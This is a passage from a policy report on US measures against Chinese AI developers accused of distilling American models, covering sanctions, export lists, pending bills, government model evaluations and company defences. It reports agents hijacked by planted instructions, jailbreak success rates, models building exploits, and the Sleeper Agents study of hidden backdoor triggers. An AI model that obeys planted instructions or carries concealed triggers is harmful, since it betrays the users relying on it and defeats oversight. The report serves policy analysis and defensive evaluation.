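Companies can also buy through subsidiaries that are not on the list. According to Just Security, the risk intelligence company Kharon found that listed Chinese technology companies had set up new subsidiaries within weeks. Commerce listed the server maker Inspur in March 2023 but took two more years to add a group of its subsidiaries. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* describes the batch of 80 entities that included them.

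In September 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. The law firm O'Melveny advised exporters that they would have to find out who owned their customers, because checking names against the government's combined screening list would no longer be enough. Washington soon suspended the rule until November 2026 as part of the trade truce with China.

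### How listed companies have fared

Huawei is the best-known case. The Commerce Department listed the telecommunications company in May 2019, and in 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. The listing hurt Huawei badly because the company made phones and needed a constant supply of advanced chips for them. Its revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021. By 2024 revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, close to the 2020 peak of 891 billion, and Huawei was selling AI chips in competition with Nvidia.

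An AI developer on the Entity List can keep using the chips it already has and rent others. Commerce listed SenseTime in October 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, but Anthropic says the company was still able to use Claude to write its distillation system. Z.AI raised more than $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong a year after Commerce added it to the list. The Business Times reported that Z.AI's delayed GLM-5.5 would have roughly 3 trillion parameters, which suggests that the company has not run out of computing power.

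Both companies might have built better models with unrestricted access to American chips, so the listings may have had more effect than this record suggests. Because Commerce listed them for reasons other than distillation, their cases are better evidence about whether a developer can survive a listing than about whether a listing would persuade it to stop copying.

### Blocking sanctions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, and then freeze property and forbid transactions. The Treasury usually picks the targets under an executive order. Americans may not deal with a blocked company or with any company in which blocked parties own at least half. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

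An existing order, first issued in 2015, covers the use of hacking and similar methods to take economic resources for commercial advantage. Just Security says this order might cover distillation but recommends a new one written for that purpose. A new order would make Washington's complaint clearer and could include milder measures than freezing all of a developer's property, such as forbidding American cloud companies to rent training capacity to that developer.

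Blocking sanctions may not cover published weights, because Congress has barred presidents from using the 1977 act to regulate trade in "information or informational materials". A federal judge relied partly on that exception in 2020 when he blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that a file of weights is information too. The government could answer that K3 is a working product, unlike a book or a film.

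The Treasury faced a similar question in 2022, when it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that obscured the source of cryptocurrency payments. It told Americans they could still copy and publish the service's open-source code, as long as they made no prohibited transaction. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could not block the parts of the software that nobody could change or control, because they were nobody's property. Moonshot cannot control copies of K3 either, but it may keep a legal interest in them through the licence, so the two cases are only partly comparable.

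### Trade-secret sanctions, the military-industrial list and indictments

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act requires the president to sanction foreign companies that he identifies as having knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft must also pose a significant threat to the security, foreign policy or economy of the United States. The president must choose at least five sanctions from a list that includes export restrictions, limits on loans and investment, and full blocking, but he can waive them in the national interest. Just Security advises against starting with this act because it would largely duplicate the other tools and depends on the unsettled trade-secret question.

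The list of Chinese military-industrial companies is narrower. The Treasury can add a company that works in China's defence or surveillance technology sectors, which bars Americans from buying its publicly traded shares. The Treasury added SenseTime in December 2021, just before the company was due to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and raised about $740 million before the end of the month.

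The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies, which mainly limits government purchasing. The Pentagon added Alibaba and the carmaker BYD in June 2026 (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). The list doesn't ban investment, but Liu (2026, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*) reported fears that tougher measures would follow. Alibaba and Baidu, a Chinese search and AI company, strongly rejected the military label. Members of Congress had asked the Pentagon in December 2025 to add DeepSeek.

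An indictment requires more evidence than a listing. Prosecutors must show a grand jury probable cause that a particular person or company committed a crime, and then prove it at trial. The charge leaves others free to trade with the accused, and its main effect is to make travel risky, because a country that has an extradition treaty with the United States may arrest them. Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, in 2018, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years for trying to steal aviation trade secrets. An indicted Moonshot engineer would be safe from arrest in China but would risk it by attending research conferences abroad.

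### What each tool would do to Moonshot

| Who is affected | Entity List | Blocking sanctions | Military-industrial list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot as a buyer | Suppliers need a licence for US-controlled goods, software and technology | Americans may sell it nothing, including services, without Treasury permission | No direct effect |
| Moonshot's investors | No direct effect | American holders may not sell their shares or receive dividends | Americans may not buy its shares if they trade publicly |
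| A US cloud firm that hosts K3 | May continue, but may not send Moonshot controlled technology | Must stop paying or contracting with Moonshot; hosting alone is legally uncertain | No direct effect |
| A startup that has downloaded K3 | May continue | May not pay Moonshot; using the copy is probably lawful but unsettled | No direct effect |

A listing would have a smaller effect on Moonshot because the United States already restricts exports of the best AI chips to all Chinese companies. The most important loss would probably be the chance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips under the eased licensing policy. Moonshot would also have trouble buying ordinary servers and software that contain American technology.

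Losing rented chips overseas would hurt Moonshot more. The Business Times reported that the company expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all access to overseas computing power. The Entity List alone would not cut off that access, but blocking sanctions would come closer, because the Treasury could threaten to sanction foreign data centres that kept serving Moonshot.

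Blocking sanctions would also prevent any American shareholders from selling their shares without permission. Alibaba, which invested about $800 million in Moonshot in 2024, would not be blocked merely for owning part of it, because the 50 per cent rule applies to companies that a blocked company owns, not to its shareholders. Treasury rules already restrict new American investment in Chinese companies that develop advanced AI, so neither tool would change much for an American fund that has not yet invested.

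Suppose a US cloud firm earns $10 million a year from hosting K3 and pays Moonshot $500,000 a year for technical support. After an Entity List designation, the firm could keep hosting the model and paying Moonshot. Its engineers would have to be careful about what they sent Moonshot, since unpublished technical details that help Moonshot improve its software could count as an export. Under blocking sanctions, the firm would have to end the support contract and put any money it owed into a frozen account. It could argue that it was still allowed to host K3 because the model was just a file on its own servers. But a company with billions in other revenue may not want to test that argument for $10 million a year, and might withdraw K3 even if the law allowed it to stay.

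A startup that runs its own copy of K3 under a free licence has no payments to stop, and the Tornado Cash ruling and the exception for information both suggest that it could keep using the model. Downloading Moonshot's next model directly from the company would be riskier than using an old copy, and paying for Moonshot's API would clearly be forbidden. If the startup relied on the cloud firm for hosting, it could lose access to K3 anyway.

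Just Security acknowledges that blocking would raise "hard questions" for companies that have built products on Chinese weights. It recommends that the Treasury prepare general licences, which permit a whole class of transactions, and give companies time to end their contracts. The Treasury could state in a general licence that Americans may keep using weights published before a certain date.

### The listings that Washington held back

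The committee approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, but Commerce did not publish the listing. Reuters reported this on 16 June 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter. More than 100 other companies were awaiting listing, including ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's largest maker of memory chips. One source counted at least 75 Chinese entities that worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models.

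The approval came before Anthropic published its accusations in February 2026, so they can't have been the reason for it. A senior State Department official made other accusations in 2025, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies to get restricted chips.

Commerce had published no additions since October 2025. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called this the longest gap in more than a decade. People familiar with the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had avoided listing Chinese companies for fear of raising tensions. TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* connected the delay to Trump's visit to Beijing. Commerce did not directly answer Reuters' questions about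 the delay but said it used many enforcement tools every day.

Bessent made his threats five weeks after the Reuters report. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that no listing had followed in the three months after the threats.

Commerce did add an Alibaba subsidiary to the Entity List on 24 November, but over chips. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reported that the department listed Singapore-based Apex Enterprise Solutions and six companies affiliated with Megaspeed, a data-centre business that officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) reported that Commerce will refuse licences for all seven by default. Alibaba itself was not listed.

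Commerce acted five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, so the administration was evidently willing to list a Chinese company's subsidiary again. It had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and had obtained Nvidia's sales records and inspected a site with Singaporean officials. It has released no comparable evidence about distillation.

### Bills that would force a decision

Two bills in Congress would require the government to identify distillers, but only the Senate's would require it to punish them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Entity List committee vote on each identified company and let the president decide whether to block its property. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 in April, but the bill tracker The Lobby (2026) shows no vote by the full House.

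The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, known as the BLADE Act, would make sanctions mandatory. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, Commerce would have to identify companies that had carried out "model extraction attacks" or supplied the false accounts. It would have to add them to the Entity List by day 210, and the president would have to block their property.

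The president could still waive either penalty by certifying to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest and explaining why in writing. This would preserve some of the bargaining power that Just Security saw in the House bill's optional sanctions, but he could not simply leave an approved listing unpublished, as happened with DeepSeek.

BLADE defines an attack very broadly. The definition would cover getting round access controls, using false credentials, or merely breaking a term that forbids customers to train other models on the answers they receive. The bill sets no minimum number of exchanges. Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers trained Qwen on about 5,000 of o1's answers. If that broke OpenAI's terms, it could count as an attack, and their university might then face the same mandatory sanctions as Alibaba unless it received a waiver.

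The definition also covers any foreign person who extracts an American closed model without permission, so it could apply to a startup in Paris as well as one in Beijing, but not to an American startup that did the same thing. This exemption would give China's Ministry of Commerce a much better example of a double standard than most of those it has used.

Critics of the House bill have objected to similar wording. The Taiwanese outlet Sun Media (2026) reported experts' concerns that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that companies can change often. It described a narrower alternative that would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, which is close to Fedasiuk's test. It also called for a public summary of the evidence behind each accusation.

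The U.S. Senate referred BLADE to its banking committee on 5 August. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. In the spring, Just Security expected that the House committee's bill might become part of the annual defence bill. The defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still before Congress on 8 December.

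In October, other lawmakers from both parties introduced a milder bill, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop guidance on countering distillation and companies would meet to discuss cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One sponsor said that staying ahead was "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewarded stealing over innovation.

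### Escalating in phases

Just Security's proposal of March 2026 would use most of these tools in stages. Commerce would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, with an exception for talks on AI safety. If the alleged extraction continued, the president would issue the new emergency order and bar American cloud companies from renting the three companies training capacity. The Treasury would block the executives, researchers and engineers directly involved, along with the resellers. It would also restrict trading in the developers' shares, and the Pentagon would add the developers to its military list. The final steps would be full blocking of the three companies and then pressure on foreign cloud providers that still served them.

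The plan would suit American users of K3, who could keep working normally through the first phase and would have warning before the last. But it leaves out Alibaba, which had more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot according to Anthropic's September figures, released after the plan was written. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and its websites connect Chinese suppliers with buyers worldwide. Blocking it would hurt far more Americans than blocking Moonshot would, so Washington might punish Moonshot, the smaller offender, instead.

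Whether the first phase would deter anyone depends on how much a listing costs the developer. Suppose again that answers worth $50 million cost $5 million to collect. A $300 million penalty then deters the developer if the chance of receiving it exceeds 15 per cent. If a listing costs a company like Moonshot only $50 million, because it already could not buy the best chips, the chance has to exceed 90 per cent. Full blocking would cost the company considerably more. However, the unpublished DeepSeek listing gives developers good reason to think the chance of any penalty is low.

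### Retaliation, evidence and trade bargaining

American AI laboratories sell little in China, so Beijing would probably retaliate elsewhere. Just Security describes China's controls on critical minerals as the most serious threat, citing research by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that found the United States had no meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths. When Commerce extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies in September 2025, Beijing responded ten days later with sweeping new controls on rare-earth exports. The two governments then suspended both measures under the trade truce. Listing Moonshot alone would be a much smaller provocation than a rule that reached thousands of companies, but Washington would have to be prepared for a similar response.

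The evidence is also weak. Just Security admits that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular developer's work, and it supports the House bill's reports to Congress partly for that reason. BLADE would also produce reports and a public list of attackers, but Commerce would need a laboratory's permission to disclose its confidential information on that list. Anthropic would therefore have considerable control over how much the public learned about accusations it first made.

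Courts give the government wide but not unlimited latitude on national security. In 2021 a federal judge found the Pentagon's evidence against Xiaomi inadequate and stopped it from treating the company as a Chinese military company, and the Pentagon soon removed Xiaomi from its list. Entity List decisions are harder to challenge because Congress has exempted them from most of the usual rules on judicial review. Foreign governments, however, do not have to defer to Washington, and the State Department would need their help to shut down resellers in their countries.

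The administration's interest in a trade deal may be the largest obstacle to sanctions. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the lack of new listings showed trade policy "overshadowing" a national security tool. Supporters of bargaining can reply that a threat gives the government more leverage before it is carried out, and that China might agree to act against false accounts in exchange for leaving Moonshot off the list. Neither government has announced such an agreement.

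Washington has traded away a penalty on a Chinese company before. In April 2018 Commerce banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American components and halted its main operations within weeks. Trump then announced that he was working with Xi to get the company back into business, and Commerce lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. If Washington imposed sanctions that seriously threatened Moonshot, the company could reasonably hope that Beijing would ask for the same treatment.

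## Limits on using Chinese models in the United States

Even full sanctions on Moonshot might leave Americans free to run the copies of K3 they already have, so some officials and members of Congress also want limits on users. They worry mainly about what Chinese models could do inside American companies and government offices, regardless of how developers trained them.

### Sending data to China and running a copy at home

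Questions typed into DeepSeek's app go to the company's servers in China, where the authorities can compel companies to hand over data. DeepSeek does not receive questions from people who use its model through an American host or run the weights on their own machines.

A local copy of a Chinese model may still write insecure code, slant its answers on political subjects or follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email. As an agent with access to a company's email and files, it could even send them abroad, although its developer has no connection to the machine.

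On 20 November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees' Republican chairmen compared the models with Huawei's network equipment, which small carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. They expect models to be harder to remove, because a company can download one, rename it and pass it on inside other products.

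The State Department objects on more political grounds. A spokesperson told CNBC that the models "are designed to advance Beijing's narratives", according to Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*.

### How DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi performed in government tests

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Any faults it found would therefore still be present if the model ran on an American server.

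NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.

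CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which wants American models to win customers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited CAISI's results in calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This possible bias is a reason to examine the choice of tests critically, but CAISI's later reports were more favorable to Chinese models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested models against publicly known hijacking attacks hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. Testers chose the most effective of 31 attacks for each model and situation, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. The model also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that software had adapted to it, though not as long as the closed US models.

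GLM-5.2 did less well at resisting misuse. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which testers asked it to work as an agent and turn known software flaws into working exploits. It seems to react more to malicious wording than to the danger of the task. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models.

CAISI also compared the models' abilities. The US models' scores here come from versions with their providers' extra safeguards switched off.

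| Test (score in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, public programming problems | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench, unpublished programming tasks | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench, building exploits for browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

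GLM-5.2 scores almost as well as the best models on the public science questions but far below them on PortBench, whose tasks CAISI keeps private so that developers can't train for them. An American company that lost access to GLM-5.2 would therefore lose a cheap model, though not the most capable one.

The Kimi models have improved quickly. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. UK AISI and CAISI found that by July 2026, K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had no active defenders. K3's safeguards did not prevent any of this work. The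 two institutes published no results on its political bias or its resistance to hijacking.

In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, but other testers also found reasons for concern. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

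Restricting American users would do little to reduce this danger, because attackers can download the weights anywhere. The House report describes break-ins at several South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A US ban would not have stopped that attacker. Restrictions on use can do more to reduce hijacking, insecure code and political bias, which affect the organisation that runs the model.

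### Distilled models and American open-weight models

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 don't fully match the State Department's claim that distillation campaigns strip out safeguards. Anthropic accuses both DeepSeek and Z.AI of extracting Claude's answers, yet Z.AI's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI tested. The care a developer takes after distillation evidently matters a great deal.

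An older experiment shows that further training can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's Llama 2 chat model on Stanford's Alpaca data, which consists of ordinary questions with answers written by an OpenAI model. The share of harmful requests that Llama 2 answered rose from 0.3 to about 16 per cent. A Chinese developer that trains its model on Claude's programming answers, or an American startup that fine-tunes K3 on its own data, could also weaken the model's refusals, though either can add safety training at the end.

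It is also unclear whether American open-weight models are safer than Chinese ones. CAISI included gpt-oss in its 2025 comparison, but the published summary gives no separate figure for it. Every American model in the GLM-5.2 report is closed. CAISI tested those models' safeguards with any extra filters their providers had, but ran GLM-5.2 without filters, as a company hosting its own copy would. The comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between Claude and a local copy of GLM, but it provides little evidence about whether Chinese training is worse than American training.

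Anyone with the weights can also remove refusals from an American model, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open-weight model. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that even this version was below its high-risk threshold. This is a better test for an open release than counting refusals, and it would work equally well on K3.

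### Behaviour that tests may miss

A developer could also train a model to behave well in tests and badly when a certain cue appears. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Sleeper Agents* by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and in some cases taught the models to hide it better.

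Finding such a cue by ordinary testing is mostly luck. If it appears in a fraction $q$ of requests and a tester tries $n$ of them at random, the chance of meeting it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If a cue appears once in 100,000 requests, 10,000 tests have about a 10 per cent chance of including it. If the cue is a secret phrase, the chance is practically zero.

No public evidence shows that a Chinese developer has planted a cue like this. The closest finding came in November 2025, when researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19 per cent of cases, and in about 27 per cent when the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. They thought sabotage unlikely and suggested that political training had affected the model's programming as a side effect.

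Ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, as the House report also warns, but they could miss faults in an American or European model too. The case for treating Chinese models differently depends on Beijing's power over their developers, which no benchmark measures. For a hospital or a power company, a sensible precaution with any model is to restrict what it can access and have people or other software check its code.

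### Government devices and purchasing

Existing limits mostly apply to government equipment. In early 2025 Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices, and New York and Virginia soon did the same. The Navy, NASA and parts of the Commerce Department also told staff not to use it. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

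Rules written around one app or one company leave gaps. A ban on DeepSeek's app does not clearly cover a state employee's use of software from an American supplier that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server. A rule that names only DeepSeek also does not cover its competitors. *Red Lines* (2026) counted at least seven Chinese developers with powerful AI systems.

The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill from June 2025, would fill part of this gap. It would require the government to maintain a public list of AI models from countries such as China and keep those models out of federal agencies, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025).

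Two later proposals are the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), from October 2026, and section 1651 of the Senate Committee on Armed Services' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The committee sent its bill to the full Senate on 15 June, but neither proposal had become law by early December. In mid-October Zhou described procurement bans as one of Washington's main alternatives to a general ban.

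Federal procurement rules can restrict the technology that companies use in their own business. Since August 2020, federal agencies have generally had to refuse contracts with companies that use Huawei equipment as an important part of any system, even one unrelated to the government's work. If Congress copied that rule for AI, a software company that sold one product to the Army might have to stop using Qwen in its customer service. A rule limited to what the government buys would affect far fewer companies.

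The Treasury and the White House science office have also discussed requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that Alibaba's Qwen powers its customer service agent. It was unclear in mid-November whether the idea was gaining support.

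A disclosure requirement could also be challenged in court. In 2014, and again in 2015, a federal appeals court struck down part of a rule as forced speech because it made companies say on their websites if they had not found their products free of minerals that fund war in the Congo. A requirement to disclose that an agent runs on Qwen would probably have a better chance of surviving a challenge, since the statement is more factual and less accusatory.

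Congress is also trying persuasion through a bill, advanced in September, that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### When an American product counts as Chinese

The two House committees began their investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

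Anysphere, an American company, made Composer 2 by fine-tuning the weights of Kimi, a Chinese model. If Congress forbade contractors to use models from Chinese developers, an Army contractor that writes software with Composer 2 could argue that an American company developed it. Congress could close this gap by extending the ban to "derivative models", meaning models made from another model by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. The ban would then cover Composer 2.

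Under the wider definition, a smaller model that Anysphere trained from scratch on Composer 2's answers would be a derivative by distillation, even though it would contain none of Moonshot's weights. An American model might also be a derivative if its training data included a few thousand of Kimi's answers among millions of other examples. Congress would also have to decide whether to count software that Composer 2 wrote, since the Army might use that software for years.

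A computing threshold would help decide when a model built on Chinese weights still counts as Chinese. The Commerce Department used such a threshold in its 2025 rule on exporting model weights. According to *The open weight paradox*, a model developed from published weights stayed exempt if the extra training took no more than $10^{25}$ operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. By Anysphere's account, its own training of Composer 2 used about three times as much computing power as the Kimi base. That is far above 10 per cent but might still be below $10^{25}$ operations. A computing threshold is a better measure of who did the work than of whether the model is safe, because extra training doesn't necessarily remove a hidden behaviour.

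Proving where a model came from is easy in one situation. If investigators have both sets of weights, they can line up the numbers $a_i$ from a layer of one model with the numbers $b_i$ from the same layer of the other and calculate their similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so the result for a fine-tuned copy is close to 1. For two separately trained layers with ten million weights each, it would typically be within about 0.0003 of zero, so a result of 0.5 would be overwhelming evidence of a common origin. A developer could disguise a copy by rearranging its internal units, but investigators can often match the units up again.

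Anysphere doesn't publish Composer 2's weights, so outsiders have to rely on what its service returns. Anysphere could easily remove the internal name that revealed its use of Kimi. Investigators would then have to compare the two models' answers, but models may give similar answers because they were trained on the same web pages or the same Claude transcripts.

Even a fairly good behavioural test would lead an agency to accuse many innocent suppliers. Suppose the agency screens 1,000 products, of which 50 use a Chinese model. If the test catches 90 per cent of those 50 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, it will flag 45 products correctly and about 48 incorrectly. The agency would then need to inspect the model weights and training records for each flagged product.

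The government can demand such records as a condition of a contract, or make suppliers certify the origin of their models and penalise false statements. Either requirement would probably work for Anysphere, which knows which model it built on, but it would work less well for a contractor whose software includes a chatbot from a supplier that bought its model from another company.

### Obstacles to a general ban

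The US government can largely choose what it buys, but banning everyone in the country from using a published model is much harder. No general ban was in force in early December 2026.

Export rules are a poor basis for limiting the use of Chinese models in the United States. They don't cover downloads into the country, and they generally exempt information that anyone can freely obtain. The Commerce Department's 2025 rule would have restricted exports of the most powerful models' weights, but it exempted open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Commerce reasoned that the benefits of publishing such weights "currently outweigh the risks". It dropped the whole rule in May 2025. Models such as GLM-5.3 could lead Commerce to judge the risks differently, but a new export rule would mainly restrict American developers who wanted to publish their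 models' weights.

A ban under the president's emergency powers would be subject to the same exception for informational materials as blocking sanctions. Congress wrote the exception in 1988 and broadened it in 1994 to cover any format. The Treasury has long interpreted it as protecting works that already exist but not ones made to order. K3's published weights already exist, so they fit that part of the test better than a model that Moonshot customised for an American client. A court would still have to decide whether weights count as information.

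Congress could avoid this exception by passing a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, relying on the risk that China could collect data about 170 million American users. That reasoning would support a ban on DeepSeek's app, but it hardly applies to a copy of K3 on a server in Virginia that sends no data to Moonshot.

If the government instead banned Chinese models on the grounds that they spread Beijing's views, it would be restricting speech because of its content, which courts rarely allow. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the Post Office in writing to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Appeals courts have also treated computer code as speech, although they let the government regulate what code does. A ban would therefore be safest from legal challenge if Congress based it on security faults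 such as hijacking. Congress would then have to explain why it banned Chinese models that passed security tests but allowed American models that failed them.

A ban would be hard to enforce on copies already downloaded, because nobody has a complete list of who holds Qwen's weights or its many derivatives. Enforcement would be easiest for models as large as K3, which most customers use through a handful of hosts. A small Qwen model fits on a laptop, so the government would rarely know that someone was using it.

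### Commerce's power over foreign technology supplies

To restrict Chinese models without a new law, the administration would most likely use an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2019. The order lets the Commerce Department block or set conditions on transactions involving information technology designed, developed or supplied by companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, if the transactions pose an unacceptable security risk. It covers using the technology as well as buying it. Commerce's rules include technology integral to AI.

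The Commerce Department first used this power to ban a company's products in June 2024, when it barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. In January 2025 it used it against a whole class of products, with a rule against Chinese and Russian software in internet-connected cars. It could take either approach to AI, by banning Moonshot's products or by restricting Chinese models in settings such as power grids and hospitals.

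However, the 2019 order rests on the same emergency powers as blocking sanctions, so the exception for information also applies to it. When Commerce banned Kaspersky's antivirus software, it exempted purely informational or educational services. Commerce would probably argue that K3 is more like the software. The order also requires some foreign interest in the property or transaction. Moonshot clearly has an interest in a paid support contract, but its interest in a free copy that an American has already downloaded is much less clear.

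A rule for cloud hosts in critical industries would be the easiest to defend. The Commerce Department could point to specific dangers, such as an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email, and could let hosts keep models that pass a security test. A nationwide ban on every Chinese model would face all the legal objections and would be almost impossible to enforce on laptops.

Commerce let people keep the Kaspersky software they already had but banned updates after 29 September 2024. That made most customers switch, because antivirus software quickly becomes useless if it can't recognise new threats. An open-weight model keeps working without updates, so if Commerce treated K3 the same way, American companies could keep using it until they wanted a better model.

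## Company defences and limits on computing power

Rules on who may use K3 can't change how Moonshot trained it. American companies and officials can act earlier by limiting Chinese developers' access to the answers from American models and the computing power they need to build a model. Both limits tightened in the autumn of 2026, and Reuters reported in late November that they were already affecting Z.AI and Moonshot.

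### Anthropic's October defences

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure refers to reasoning tokens.

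Anthropic concentrated on protecting its models' reasoning because distillers value it most. In the company's own test, a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's complete reasoning solved 80.4 per cent of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8 per cent, according to the Chinese journalist 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. The difference is 43 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The degree of protection depends on the student's score before training, which 许 does not give. If the student started at 70 per cent, using summaries removed more than four-fifths of the gain. If it started at 50 per cent, using them removed less than a third.

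In August, researchers from three institutes showed that reasoning hidden by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could be recovered, according to the software newsletter ByteByteGo. Anthropic has since restricted what customers can do with its models' hidden reasoning. API customers normally send the whole conversation back with each request, which lets them alter the earlier parts. Accounts opened after 31 August cannot alter those parts when using Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting reasoning.

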